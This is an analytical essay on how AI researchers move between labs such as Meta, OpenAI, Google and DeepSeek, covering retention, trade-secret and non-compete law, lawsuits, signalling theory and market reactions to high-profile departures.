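The Muse agent can send email, book travel, shop and track long-running tasks, according to Dünya's *Zuckerberg’in peşinden koştuğu yapay zekâ yıldızı Meta’dan ayrılıyor*. It is the closest thing so far to the memo's "personal superintelligence", though a human assistant could do the same tasks. Earlier in the year, Meta had hired the team behind Dreamer, a start-up that helped people build AI agents.

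Meta's position in December 2026 is less impressive than in April. OpenAI has since moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.2. The strongest public models still come from those two companies and Google. Meta is close enough to count as a frontier lab, but it has not led the field with any general model since founding the division.

### Who stayed

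Some recruits left before the lab had produced anything. Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI in August 2025 after a few weeks in TBD Lab. At least eight people left the division in its first two months, according to a Business Insider count cited by Gizmodo, and some of them had worked at Meta for years. A Meta spokesperson called this normal.

Meta also stressed that two others who had left, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, belonged to the larger division, not TBD Lab. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) dismissed this distinction as trivial. It matters for judging Zuckerberg's small team, but not much for judging whether Meta was a pleasant place to work. Accounts of Verma's case differ. Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he backed out before joining.

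The Financial Times reported that Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, threatened to return to OpenAI soon after he joined Meta. In late July Meta announced that he was the lab's chief scientist (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). The title may have been a concession to keep him, but Zuckerberg said that Zhao had been the lab's lead scientist from the first day, so it may only have formalized his existing role.

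The table shows what is known about the eleven people in the memo 17 months later.

| Name | Earlier work | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | Reasoning models, OpenAI | Left in November 2026 |
| Shuchao Bi | Voice and reasoning models, OpenAI | Probably still at Meta |
| Huiwen Chang | Image generation, OpenAI | Unknown |
| Ji Lin | Reasoning and multimodal models, OpenAI | Unknown |
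| Joel Pobar | Running trained models efficiently, Anthropic | Unknown |
| Jack Rae | Pretraining and reasoning, Google | Unknown |
| Hongyu Ren | Reasoning models and post-training, OpenAI | Unknown |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Voice models, Sesame | Unknown |
| Pei Sun | Post-training and reasoning, Google | Unknown |
| Jiahui Yu | Multimodal and reasoning models, OpenAI | Left in August 2026 to found a company |
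| Shengjia Zhao | ChatGPT and synthetic data, OpenAI | Probably still at Meta, as chief scientist |

Two of the eleven have left, two have probably stayed, and it is unclear where the other seven are. Yu's departure was the more visible. 凤凰网's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026) reports that he had led TBD Lab's multimodal work and that his team had released Muse Spark, Muse Image and Muse Video since April. He said he wanted to work on something vital to humanity's future that few people were exploring, but didn't say what.

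The same article says seven of the eleven are of Chinese descent and, of those seven, mentions only Yu as having left. This weakly suggests that Chang, Lin, Ren and Sun were still at Meta in mid-August, but it doesn't show whether they were there in December.

SignalFire's older figures imply that Meta as a whole lost about 20% of its recruits each year. At that rate, three of the eleven would have left by now. The two known departures are not unusual, but if three of the seven uncertain cases have also left, the group has lost people much faster than Meta usually does.

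Some of the most expensive recruits were not on the list. Pang, whose package was reportedly worth more than $200 million, left for OpenAI in February 2026 after seven months, before the lab had released a model. Andrew Tulloch stayed about 11 months and, as Albergotti reported, waited for the Muse launch before leaving. The timing matters to Meta because a researcher who leaves during development may be the only person who fully understands an unfinished experiment, while one who leaves after a launch has at least finished a piece of work.

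Meta has also kept recruiting, paying record sums to replace the experienced staff it was losing. Fried confirmed in August 2026 that Luke Metz had joined from OpenAI, and Joshua Gross had come from Thinking Machines to lead engineering teams. But Thinking Machines had hired Soumith Chintala, the creator of PyTorch, from Meta and made him its chief technology officer, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. Bert Maher, an engineer, left for Anthropic after 12 years at Meta.

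### Whether the hiring worked

Meta roughly kept the promise in Zuckerberg's memo to reach the frontier in about a year. Within ten months, it had one of the five best models on a respected index. In August 2025, many observers took the reorganisations and early exits as signs of failure, but the analyst Mike Proulx told Fortune (2025) that changes of direction were inevitable in such a fast-moving field. Muse Spark's performance suggests that he was right.

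Zuckerberg seems to have been less satisfied. In July 2026, three months after Muse Spark's release, he reportedly said that progress had been disappointing. Meta pays more for researchers than any other company, so it presumably hoped to rank higher than fourth, and its competitors were still improving.

The cost is hard to judge because most of it was not pay. Meta's capital spending rose from $28 billion in 2023 to about $72 billion in 2025. If each of the eleven had received $200 million over four years, their pay would have cost $550 million a year, less than 1% of capital spending in 2025. The Scale investment was far larger than their pay, though Meta received shares for it. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reports a plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years. With spending on that scale,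 Meta would have risked more by hiring the wrong researchers than by overpaying.

Meta could easily pay the researchers from its advertising revenue. Advertising brought in more than $40 billion a quarter when the lab began, so a 1% increase would be worth at least $1.6 billion a year. A better assistant might produce that increase by keeping people in Meta's apps longer. The extra revenue would be far less than the cost of the data centres, and Meta has not shown how much of its advertising growth, if any, comes from the Muse models.

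Even a clear success would not prove that the new researchers caused it. Between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, Meta also changed its leaders, its computing systems and its data, and it bought many more chips. The old team might also have recovered without them, since Llama 3.1 had been close to the leading models in 2024 and Llama 4 may have been an unusually bad result. In January 2025, DeepSeek had published its method for training a reasoning model, which Meta's existing staff could have used without recruits from OpenAI.

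Microsoft is the nearest comparison. Its first reasoning model came seven months after it announced its superintelligence team and performed about as well as an older Chinese model. Meta's model took two months longer and performed considerably better. But Meta had been training large models for years, while Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had restricted its attempts to do so until October 2025. Meta's earlier experience could explain the difference as much as its recruits do.

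Zuckerberg originally planned for the old team to finish Llama 4.1 and 4.2 while the newcomers built their own model. That would have provided better evidence, because outsiders could have compared two groups with the same employer and access to the same chips. But Meta dissolved the old team's unit after two months, and by January 2026 it had released neither Llama 4.1 nor 4.2.

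## What knowledge moves with a researcher, and what the law restricts

Meta hired people who had built reasoning models at OpenAI and Google for what they had learned there as well as for their future work. The law lets researchers use some of that knowledge anywhere but reserves the rest for their old employer, even if they carry it only in memory.

### What a researcher can carry

| What the researcher takes | Example | Use at a new employer in California |
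|---|---|---|
| General skill | Finding the fault in a failing training run | Lawful |
| Tacit knowledge | A sense of which ideas stop working in large models | Usually lawful, unless it amounts to a specific secret result |
| Specific training methods | The exact mix of data for one stage of training | Unlawful while the method is secret, lawful once it is public |
| Documents and code | Source code, slides, records of experiments | Unlawful if confidential |

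Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing and find hard to write down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with people who already had a working laser.

Much of a senior researcher's tacit knowledge concerns failed experiments, which labs rarely publish. Suppose that one of 20 ideas will work and that each costs $5 million to test. A lab that tests them in random order needs 10.5 tests on average, at a cost of $52.5 million. If a new recruit remembers that 15 of the ideas fail, the lab needs an average of only three tests to find the one that works among the remaining five, at a cost of $15 million. The recruit saves the lab an average of $37.5 million without revealing any method that works. The old employer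 would probably never find out, because outsiders can't see which experiments a rival skipped.

US law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by Beck Reed Riden, a Boston law firm that specialises in trade secret disputes, argues that the weights of frontier models and the methods behind them easily meet this definition. The results of failed experiments can also qualify. A researcher who memorises a secret has no more right to use it than one who copies the file.

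But California also protects employees' right to use their own knowledge. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) cites a 2020 case in which an appeal court reasoned that punishing a former employee for using such knowledge would be like imposing a non-compete agreement after the fact. A researcher who advises a new lab against an experiment may not know whether they are exercising their own judgement or disclosing the old lab's results.

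### Two studies of AI workers

Two recent studies try to measure what firms gain by hiring AI workers from one another. Both use career histories from Revelio Labs, a data company, and identify AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for keywords. The workers found this way include AI staff at banks and retailers, and only a tiny minority build frontier models.

In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023, which included about 1.2 million AI workers. For each of 3,502 listed US firms, they calculated the average share of AI workers in the workforces of the companies it had hired AI workers from, giving more weight to companies that had supplied more people. They then tested whether this average helped predict the hiring firm's sales, after accounting for its materials, capital and staff.

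Wang and colleagues found that a firm that hired from companies with twice the share of AI workers had sales only about 0.35% higher. Earlier research had found a larger effect for IT workers, but they made up about 2% of the workforce, compared with about 0.2% for AI workers. Relative to the number of workers, Wang and colleagues estimate that the AI effect is two to three times the IT effect.

They also concluded that firms benefited most from hiring people from flat organisations, where staff learn a wider range of tasks. However, they measured flatness as a company's number of employees divided by its number of job levels, and counted at most 12 levels. A company with 120,000 employees on 12 levels would score 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees on three levels would score 20. The measure therefore mostly reflects size, and the result may only mean that people from large companies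 are more valuable recruits.

Good firms may attract people from good AI teams but would have sold more even without them. To address this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly US states enforce non-compete agreements. These differences affect who can move but should have little direct effect on the hiring firm's sales. The estimated effect on sales remained positive but grew larger, and they drew conclusions only about its direction.

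*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps job moves between listed companies within the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, using about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. It ranks the companies by PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it hires from others that score highly.

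AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of recruiters hired 55.8% of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But the leading companies changed often. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the companies in the top tenth by PageRank were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. In Southeast Asia, only 32% stayed in the top tenth.

A company whose score rose by one standard deviation was worth about 2.3% more the following year, after accounting for its size and its number of AI workers. Li and colleagues compared companies that had jumped up the ranking with similar ones that had not. The companies that had jumped gained about 10% in value afterwards, with a plausible range from less than 1% to about 21%, but their profits did not clearly rise.

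This pattern could arise because recruits bring useful knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it could also arise because companies with good prospects attract both staff and investors. Their data end in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT and cover only listed companies, so they leave out OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither study can show what a lab gains from hiring one of the few people who have led a frontier training run.

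### Training recipes in China

Reporting from China is more directly about frontier AI work, but it covers only individual cases. Researchers there use "recipe" to mean a model's size, data mix, order of training stages and the small tricks that make them work. According to the 36Kr article that Wallstreetcn carried, labs that bid for core researchers are really trying to buy recipes.

One example is Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to the GLM-4.5 models of the Chinese lab Zhipu. An industry source told 36Kr that he joined Moonshot in 2026 and worked mainly on the later training stages that teach a model to program as an agent, which had been Zhipu's strength. Moonshot's K3 technical report lists him as an author. ByteDance usually recruits from other labs, but its Seed division also lost nearly 70 key technical staff in 2025.

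Researchers can reveal part of a lab's methods before they leave. 36Kr describes job interviews as the most common way for technical details to leak, because some candidates explain how their current team does things.

凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek has lost core authors to three larger companies. Wang Bingxuan, who worked on its first language model, went to Tencent. Luo Fuli, a main contributor to V3, went to Xiaomi, and Guo Daya, a main author of the paper on the R1 reasoning model, went to ByteDance. The technical report for DeepSeek's V4 lists nearly 300 authors and marks ten core researchers as having left. That is only about 3% of the names, but those who left had worked on several of the lab's main lines of research.

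Guo's move is the most informative, because DeepSeek had already published R1's training method and weights. ByteDance still reportedly gave him a package worth nearly 100 million yuan (about $14 million). If that rumour is true, ByteDance must have thought he knew a great deal that the paper left out, or that he would have more ideas as good as those behind R1. DeepSeek remained one of China's leading labs after these departures, so losing researchers who knew some of its methods did not stop it from developing new ones.

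### How fast methods spread

The spread of reasoning models gives a rough idea of how quickly a method reaches other labs. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and revealed little about how it had trained the model.

| Developer | First reasoning model | Release | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | 10 weeks |
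| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | 14 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 19 months |

Ten weeks is hardly enough time to hire someone from OpenAI, let alone train a model with their help. The first labs to follow OpenAI had probably been working on similar ideas already, and learned from o1 that the approach was worth pursuing. The table also understates OpenAI's lead. Reuters reported on an early version of the project, then called Q*, in November 2023, a year before DeepSeek's first reasoning model.

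A delay of about a year would be normal in other industries. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that competitors generally knew how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Reading published papers is the cheapest way to learn a method. DeepSeek published a description of R1's training in January 2025, but Meta still took almost 15 months to release a reasoning model. A lab can't learn from a paper why its own attempt is failing. Meta also had to rebuild its data and computing systems, so a lack of experienced people explains only part of the delay.

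Labs can also learn from a competitor's model. If its weights are open, they can inspect and adapt it, although the weights contain no record of the failed experiments behind them. If the model is closed, they can still distill it by training their own model on its answers. DeepSeek used R1's answers to make much smaller models better at reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users partly to protect its competitive advantage. Beck Reed Riden says it is less clear whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets than whether its weights can.

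A lab can use distillation to reproduce much of what another lab's model does, but it doesn't learn how to build the next model that way. Broad ideas, such as training models to reason, probably spread faster through papers and competitors' products than through recruits. Recruits matter more when a lab has to make such an idea work in a large training run.

### Non-competes and garden leave

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce most of these agreements since 1872. According to Mondaq, laws that took effect in January 2024 also let employees sue over such clauses, required employers to tell staff that the clauses were void, and extended the ban to agreements signed in other states.

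Courts in many places outside California can also bar someone from a very similar job on the grounds that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there. California's courts reject this doctrine because it would in effect bring back non-competes, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a researcher there can leave one and start at another within days.

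Britain is stricter, and its courts will enforce a non-compete that goes no further than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. British employers also use garden leave, a paid period after resignation when an employee may not start work for a rival.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind was stopping some departing staff from working for competitors for six months, and some senior researchers for a year, while continuing to pay them. Google said it used non-competes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about their notice periods and non-competes.

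Garden leave mainly reduces the value of the specific methods a researcher knows, which the old employer has the strongest claim to protect. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the best training method a researcher knew on leaving will need about 2.4 times as much compute after six months, and six times as much after a year, as the best method then available needs for the same performance. General skill and judgement lose their value more slowly. Garden leave also gives a researcher who could work in either place a reason to prefer California.

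### Trade-secret suits

Trade-secret law is one of the few remedies employers have where they can't stop people from joining a competitor. Mondaq reports that companies filed a record 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than the year before.

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, on 28 August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating a computer access law and committing fraud. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the company alleges that Li resigned three days after selling about $7 million of its shares. xAI also alleges that he later admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets. Li has denied wrongdoing, as The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against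 OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* notes.

A judge temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that his lawyer raised the possibility of a criminal case at the hearing. No judgment in xAI's suit against him appears to be public.

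xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had recruited eight xAI employees as part of a plan to obtain secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She found that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees but had not alleged any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026).

xAI tried again with a narrower claim about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026 and did not allow another. Even if Li had disclosed secrets in the presentation, she ruled, OpenAI would only have received them passively, which is not misappropriation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her concern that a different ruling could expose employers to liability "any time they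 inquire about a candidate's past work".

xAI's early success against Li had also weakened its case against OpenAI. Because he never started work there, OpenAI had no opportunity to use whatever he had allegedly taken.

In an August brief, xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse the dismissal, arguing that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" and given bad actors a way to avoid liability, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. OpenAI asked for just over $1 million in legal fees. Lin denied the request on 30 September, ruling that xAI's allegations had fallen short but were not "objectively specious", according to Konnath's *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (2026).

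If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a court inferred that a new company had used stolen code, partly because the company demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a key employee left the older firm. Beck Reed Riden points out that this reasoning is harder to apply to AI labs, which release models with new abilities all the time. It is also hard to trace one ability of a finished model back to one file.

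Trade secret theft leaves better evidence when it involves physical products. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over devices that OpenAI is developing, and alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief asked job candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews. OpenAI denies the allegations. On 14 October it agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, after the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*.

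Copying files can also lead to prison. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets after he copied documents about the company's AI chips and data centres. A researcher who takes only what they remember runs much less risk, because prosecutors would have no copied files to use as evidence.

### Why labs can't agree to stop hiring from each other

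Labs could save a lot of money by promising not to recruit one another's staff. Silicon Valley companies made such agreements in the 2000s, including one between Apple and Google not to approach each other's employees. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer in 2007, Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, and Google dismissed the recruiter.

The US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over such agreements in September 2010, and Lucasfilm that December. All seven settled and promised not to make similar agreements for five years. A class action on behalf of about 64,000 employees followed. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million. In 2014 the judge rejected a $324.5 million offer from the other four companies as too low, and in 2015 she approved $415 million. The two settlements came to about $6,800 per employee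 before legal fees.

Agreements like these are illegal for much the same reason as price-fixing, since the employers are buyers who agree not to outbid each other. In the earlier auction example, the researcher would have lost about $50 million if the third lab had promised the winner not to bid.

Since 2016 the Justice Department has warned that it may criminally prosecute companies for plain no-poaching agreements. A lab may still decide on its own not to recruit from a competitor, and a limited promise not to hire can be lawful as part of a genuine joint project. But a general no-poaching agreement between OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta would be the kind the department challenged in 2010, when Google and Apple were among the companies that settled.

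### Shorter leads and more secrecy

When researchers move freely between labs, good methods spread, but each lab can earn less from discovering them. Suppose a lab spends $500 million to develop a training method, which then earns it $100 million a month until a competitor catches up. With a 12-month lead, the lab makes $700 million in profit. If a departing researcher helps a competitor catch up after four months, the lab loses $100 million. A lab that expected this might not do the research.

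The benefit to everyone else may be much larger than the lab's loss. If four competitors would each have spent $500 million to rediscover the method, the researcher's move could save them up to $2 billion, which they could spend on new ideas. The lab that lost the researcher also hires from its competitors, so it gets some of their discoveries in return. A leading lab has more to lose from this exchange than a company that is catching up, as Meta was in 2025.

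Free movement has not discouraged investment much so far. California has some of the world's most mobile engineers and several of the best-funded labs. The state's ban on non-competes may not be the only reason engineers there move so often. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick and colleagues found that the area's computer workers changed employers unusually often, but that workers in other Californian industries, who had the same legal protection, did not.

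Labs have responded by sharing less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. In July it reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had clearance for the project.

A researcher who knows only one part of a training recipe can take only that part to a competitor. But that researcher can't keep the whole system in mind, which is what Zuckerberg wanted his small team to do. Secrecy also means that fewer junior researchers gain the experience to lead a training run, so the people who already have it become harder to replace and more expensive to keep.

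## What hiring and new teams show about competition and the pace of progress

Labs now publish less about their methods, so outsiders often judge them by whom they hire and which teams they announce. An expensive hire or a new superintelligence team might mean that the company has fallen behind, that its leaders expect AGI soon, or that the whole field is speeding up. Commentators tend to treat these explanations as one, although any of them can be true without the others.

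### Three separate claims

A company that is losing customers because its models are weak has a reason to hire even if its leaders think AGI is decades away. Leaders who expect AGI soon may see no need for a new team if their company is already ahead. Kahn (2026) notes in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* that Anthropic has said recursive self-improvement is close, but Anthropic has no separate superintelligence team.

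Researchers' pay is also a poor measure of how fast the field is moving. If improvements become harder to find, the few people who can still find them become more valuable, so pay could rise while progress slows. Similarly, football transfer fees rose enormously after 2000, largely because television companies paid the clubs more, so the increase is a poor measure of how much the players improved.

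The claims are loosely connected. A company that improves at a constant rate will fall behind if its rivals speed up, but it will also fall behind if it makes a bad decision about its next model, as Meta did with Llama 4.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when an action reveals something an observer can't check. Suppose able workers produce 2 units and others produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. A year of education costs an able worker half a unit and anyone else a whole unit. Employers pay 2 to people with at least a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. Studying for a year and a half therefore raises a worker's pay by 1, but it costs an able worker 0.75 and anyone else 1.5. Only able workers study, so employers can rely on the qualification even if the course taught nothing useful.

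The signal works because the two groups face different costs. If the course cost everyone 0.75, everyone would take it and employers would learn nothing. For the same reason, a huge pay package is weaker evidence of what a company's leaders expect than its size suggests. Meta earns $250 million from advertising in about 14 hours, so it could afford Matt Deitke's package whether its leaders expected superintelligence or only wanted a better assistant.

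Economists call statements that take no money or effort to make "cheap talk". Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such statements can still convey information, but they convey less as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. A lab benefits when recruits, investors and customers believe it is close to AGI, so they should discount its claims about how close it is.

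OpenAI's leaders have changed how they talk about AGI several times. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was calling the term unhelpful (Goldman, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, 2025). Information Age reports that he later called it an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested that AGI was "sort of" here. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

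A year earlier, Brockman's remark could have had legal consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. According to the blogger Siegler, Brockman noted that this was no longer the case.

The word "superintelligence" has become even less informative. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The order defines the new term as covering the same technologies (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*). Some agencies were still using "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Names can also mislead in the private sector. Someone counting AGI teams from headlines might mistakenly include the DeepMind Institute, which is a forum where researchers from inside and outside Google discuss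 big questions about AGI (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*).

The table ranks five common moves from the easiest to fake to the hardest.

| Move | Cost to a company that doesn't mean it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A name | Almost none | How the company wants recruits and investors to see it |
| A memo | Some credibility, if it contains dated predictions that prove wrong | What the leaders want their staff to believe |
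| A senior hire | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Which skills the company lacks or wants to keep from rivals |
| A reserved compute budget | The revenue those chips could have earned, every quarter | How much the leaders will sacrifice for long-term research |
| A renegotiated contract | Whatever the other side demands in return | Which outcomes both sides take seriously |

A compute budget is stronger evidence of a company's commitment than a senior hire, because the company has to keep paying for the chips while other managers ask for them. At the rental price assumed earlier, 10,000 chips cost about $175 million a year. But outsiders usually learn of such a budget only from the company, and until the team has used the chips, the promise is no stronger evidence than a memo.

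Contracts are the strongest evidence of what labs expect because someone with opposing interests has to agree to them. Microsoft and OpenAI bargained in 2025 over what would happen after AGI, so both must have thought it possible before their agreement ended. They dropped the AGI clause six months later, which makes it hard to argue that either company saw AGI as both imminent and easy to recognise.

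### How far an announcement should move an observer

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's leaders expect superintelligence within five years. The company then announces a superintelligence team. The observer should update by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(announcement | they expect it) / P(announcement | they don't)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's leaders expect superintelligence, and the company then announces a superintelligence team. Suppose also that 60% of companies whose leaders expect superintelligence would announce such a team, and that 50% of other companies would too, because the name helps with recruiting. Multiplying the original odds of 0.25 (20 to 80) by 0.6/0.5 gives 0.3, which is a probability of about 23%, three percentage points higher than before.

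Suppose the company instead gives half its chips to a project that won't produce anything to sell for three years. If 30% of companies that expect superintelligence would do this, but only 5% of the others would, the odds that this company expects it rise sixfold to 1.5, a probability of 60%.

Five independent signals, each as weak as the announcement, would together raise the probability from 20% to about 38%. But a memo, a recruiting page and three interviews that repeat the same message are not independent, so they may add little to the announcement.

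Leaders' expectations are also only indirect evidence of what will happen. Suppose the observer gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within five years and thinks leaders are twice as likely to expect it if it is coming as if it isn't. Learning for certain that leaders expect it would raise the observer's estimate to about 18%, while the announcement alone would raise it to only 10.3%.

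The same announcement can be much better evidence that the company is behind. If 60% of companies that had fallen behind would announce a team, but only 20% of companies near the front would, an observer who initially saw a 50% chance that the company was behind should raise it to 75%. These numbers are invented, but the record of who founded such teams gives some indication of whether they are reasonable.

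### Who founded the teams

| Organisation | Date | Position at the time | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AGI group | 2023 | Behind | ChatGPT's success |
| ByteDance, Seed Edge | January 2025 | Strong in China, behind the best US labs | The release of DeepSeek's V3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Behind | Llama 4's poor reception |
| Microsoft, MAI Superintelligence Team | November 2025 | Behind | A new contract with OpenAI |
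| OpenAI, self-improvement team | Known by July 2026 | Among the leaders | Lilian Weng's return |
| Google, reorganisation of its AI leadership | August 2026 | Slipping on some rankings | The loss of several senior researchers |

Four of the five companies that set up new teams were behind at the time. The Decoder notes that Microsoft's first large in-house models had fallen short of the competition. Just before Meta's lab began, Goldman reported that one investor knew of three candidates Meta had lost to OpenAI and Anthropic despite its offers. She also wrote that companies increasingly used the pursuit of superintelligence to attract talent. This gives a company a reason to announce a superintelligence team regardless of what its leaders believe.

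This pattern partly reflects how the companies are organised. OpenAI and Anthropic have less need for a separate team because the whole company shares the aim such a team would have. Not every company that falls behind announces a team, either. Apple was also behind in 2025 but did not present its response as a superintelligence project. Start-ups such as Ineffable Intelligence were neither ahead nor behind, because they had no earlier models to compare with those of other companies.

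Meta reorganised after a disappointing model, Microsoft after a change in its contract and Amazon after a competitor's success. A company with private reasons to expect AGI might instead reorganise soon after a breakthrough of its own. OpenAI's team is the most plausible exception, since AI was already doing a growing share of research when Weng joined the team.

Leaders' warnings may be more informative than their boasts. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's lab, recently wrote that superintelligence was coming soon and that people would struggle to control fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement. Such a statement could invite regulation of his own work, but it also makes Meta's product sound powerful, so it is imperfect evidence of what he believes.

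### Alphabet's shares in June 2026

Noam Shazeer announced on Thursday 18 June 2026 that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, were up 0.12% at $368.48 just before the market closed that day, according to MarketBeat's *Why a SpaceX IPO Could Be a Major Catalyst for GOOGL Stock*. The television commentator Jim Cramer thought it strange that the stock had hardly reacted, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jim Cramer Calls Noam Shazeer's Jump to OpenAI a 'Coup'* (2026).

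*Google VP of Engineering Noam Shazeer Resigns From Tech Giant* (Raghunath, 2026) gives a conflicting share price of $364 as of 17 June and a fall of 3%. The higher price is probably right, because Quartz (2026) put the shares at about $346.30 during Monday's trading, down 5.9%, which implies that they had closed at about $368 before the weekend.

John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic on Friday 19 June. US markets were closed for a three-day weekend (KRMG, *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 6/22/2026*, 2026), so investors couldn't respond until Monday 22 June. Alphabet's shares then fell by as much as 7% and closed down 5.2%. This was their steepest one-day fall since May 2025 (Thairath, *Google Parent Alphabet Shares Plunge Most in a Year*, 2026). Alphabet has about 12 billion shares, so it lost roughly $230 billion in market value.

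Shares in other large technology companies also fell that day. *US Stocks Close Mixed Pressured by Megacaps* (Couto, 2026) reports falls of 4.4% for Amazon, 3.2% for Microsoft and 2.7% for Meta, although neither Shazeer nor Jumper had just left any of these companies. Investors were worried about spending on AI, and bond yields were rising. SpaceX, in which Alphabet owns a large stake, fell 16.4% after announcing a bond sale. The Express Tribune's *Alphabet's SpaceX bet grows to $94b* (2026) values that stake at about $94 billion at the end of June, so SpaceX's fall probably accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of Alphabet's fall.

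Amazon, Microsoft and Meta fell by an average of 3.4%. If Alphabet would otherwise have fallen by the same amount, and we subtract the effect of SpaceX, about 1.4 points of its fall remain, or roughly $60 billion. Comparing Alphabet with the Nasdaq Composite instead, which fell only 1.3%, leaves about 3.5 points, or $155 billion. The three companies are probably the better comparison because they were also spending heavily on AI. A difference of 1.4 points is small enough to occur on a day without any important news about Alphabet.

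Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had given investors another reason to sell. Quartz reports that he argued AI was becoming a commodity in a Wall Street Journal interview published on Sunday. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the one about researchers leaving Google. If models are becoming interchangeable, it matters less who builds Google's, and the departures should have worried investors less.

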